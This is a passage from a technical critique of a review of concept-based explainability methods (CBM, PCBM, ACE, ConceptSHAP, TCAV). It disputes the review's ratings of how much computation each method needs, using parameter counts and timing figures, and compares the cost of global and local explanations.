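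Shams Khoozani and colleagues rate the amount of computation a CBM needs as "high" and the amount a PCBM needs as "low". This is right for someone who already has a trained classifier, but someone starting from nothing has to train a network either way, and the CBM's concept layer adds little to that. The CBM's heavy computation comes from training the encoder. The reviewers attribute it to yes-or-no concepts, but the measurements don't support this. The largest layer of yes-or-no concepts timed in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* had 231,000 parameters, about 1% of the number in the full CBM above.

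The review's "low" rating for ACE is fair for a few classes but not for a thousand. For ConceptSHAP, "low" is fair only if the analyst samples the subsets and reuses *g*. The review does not rate TCAV. "Low" would be fair for TCAV with FastCAV, but with an SVM the amount of computation depends on the number of concepts and random sets.

Global explanations from concept-based methods don't always need more computation than local ones. In a PCBM, the global explanation is the table of weights, which needs no further computation once the model exists, while each local explanation needs a forward pass. The reviewers also claim that global explanations need heavy computation and local ones little, which is true when comparing ACE with a heatmap, since a heatmap may need only one forward and one backward pass.

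With TCAV, a local explanation takes nearly as much time to compute as a global one. Training 30 CAVs for one concept with an SVM takes about 41 seconds at the rerun's speed, whether the analyst then computes a gradient for one zebra photograph or for fifty. Some local scores take more computation than a global one. Integrated gradients with 50 steps needs 50 gradients for a single photograph, as many as TCAV needs for a class of 50 photographs.
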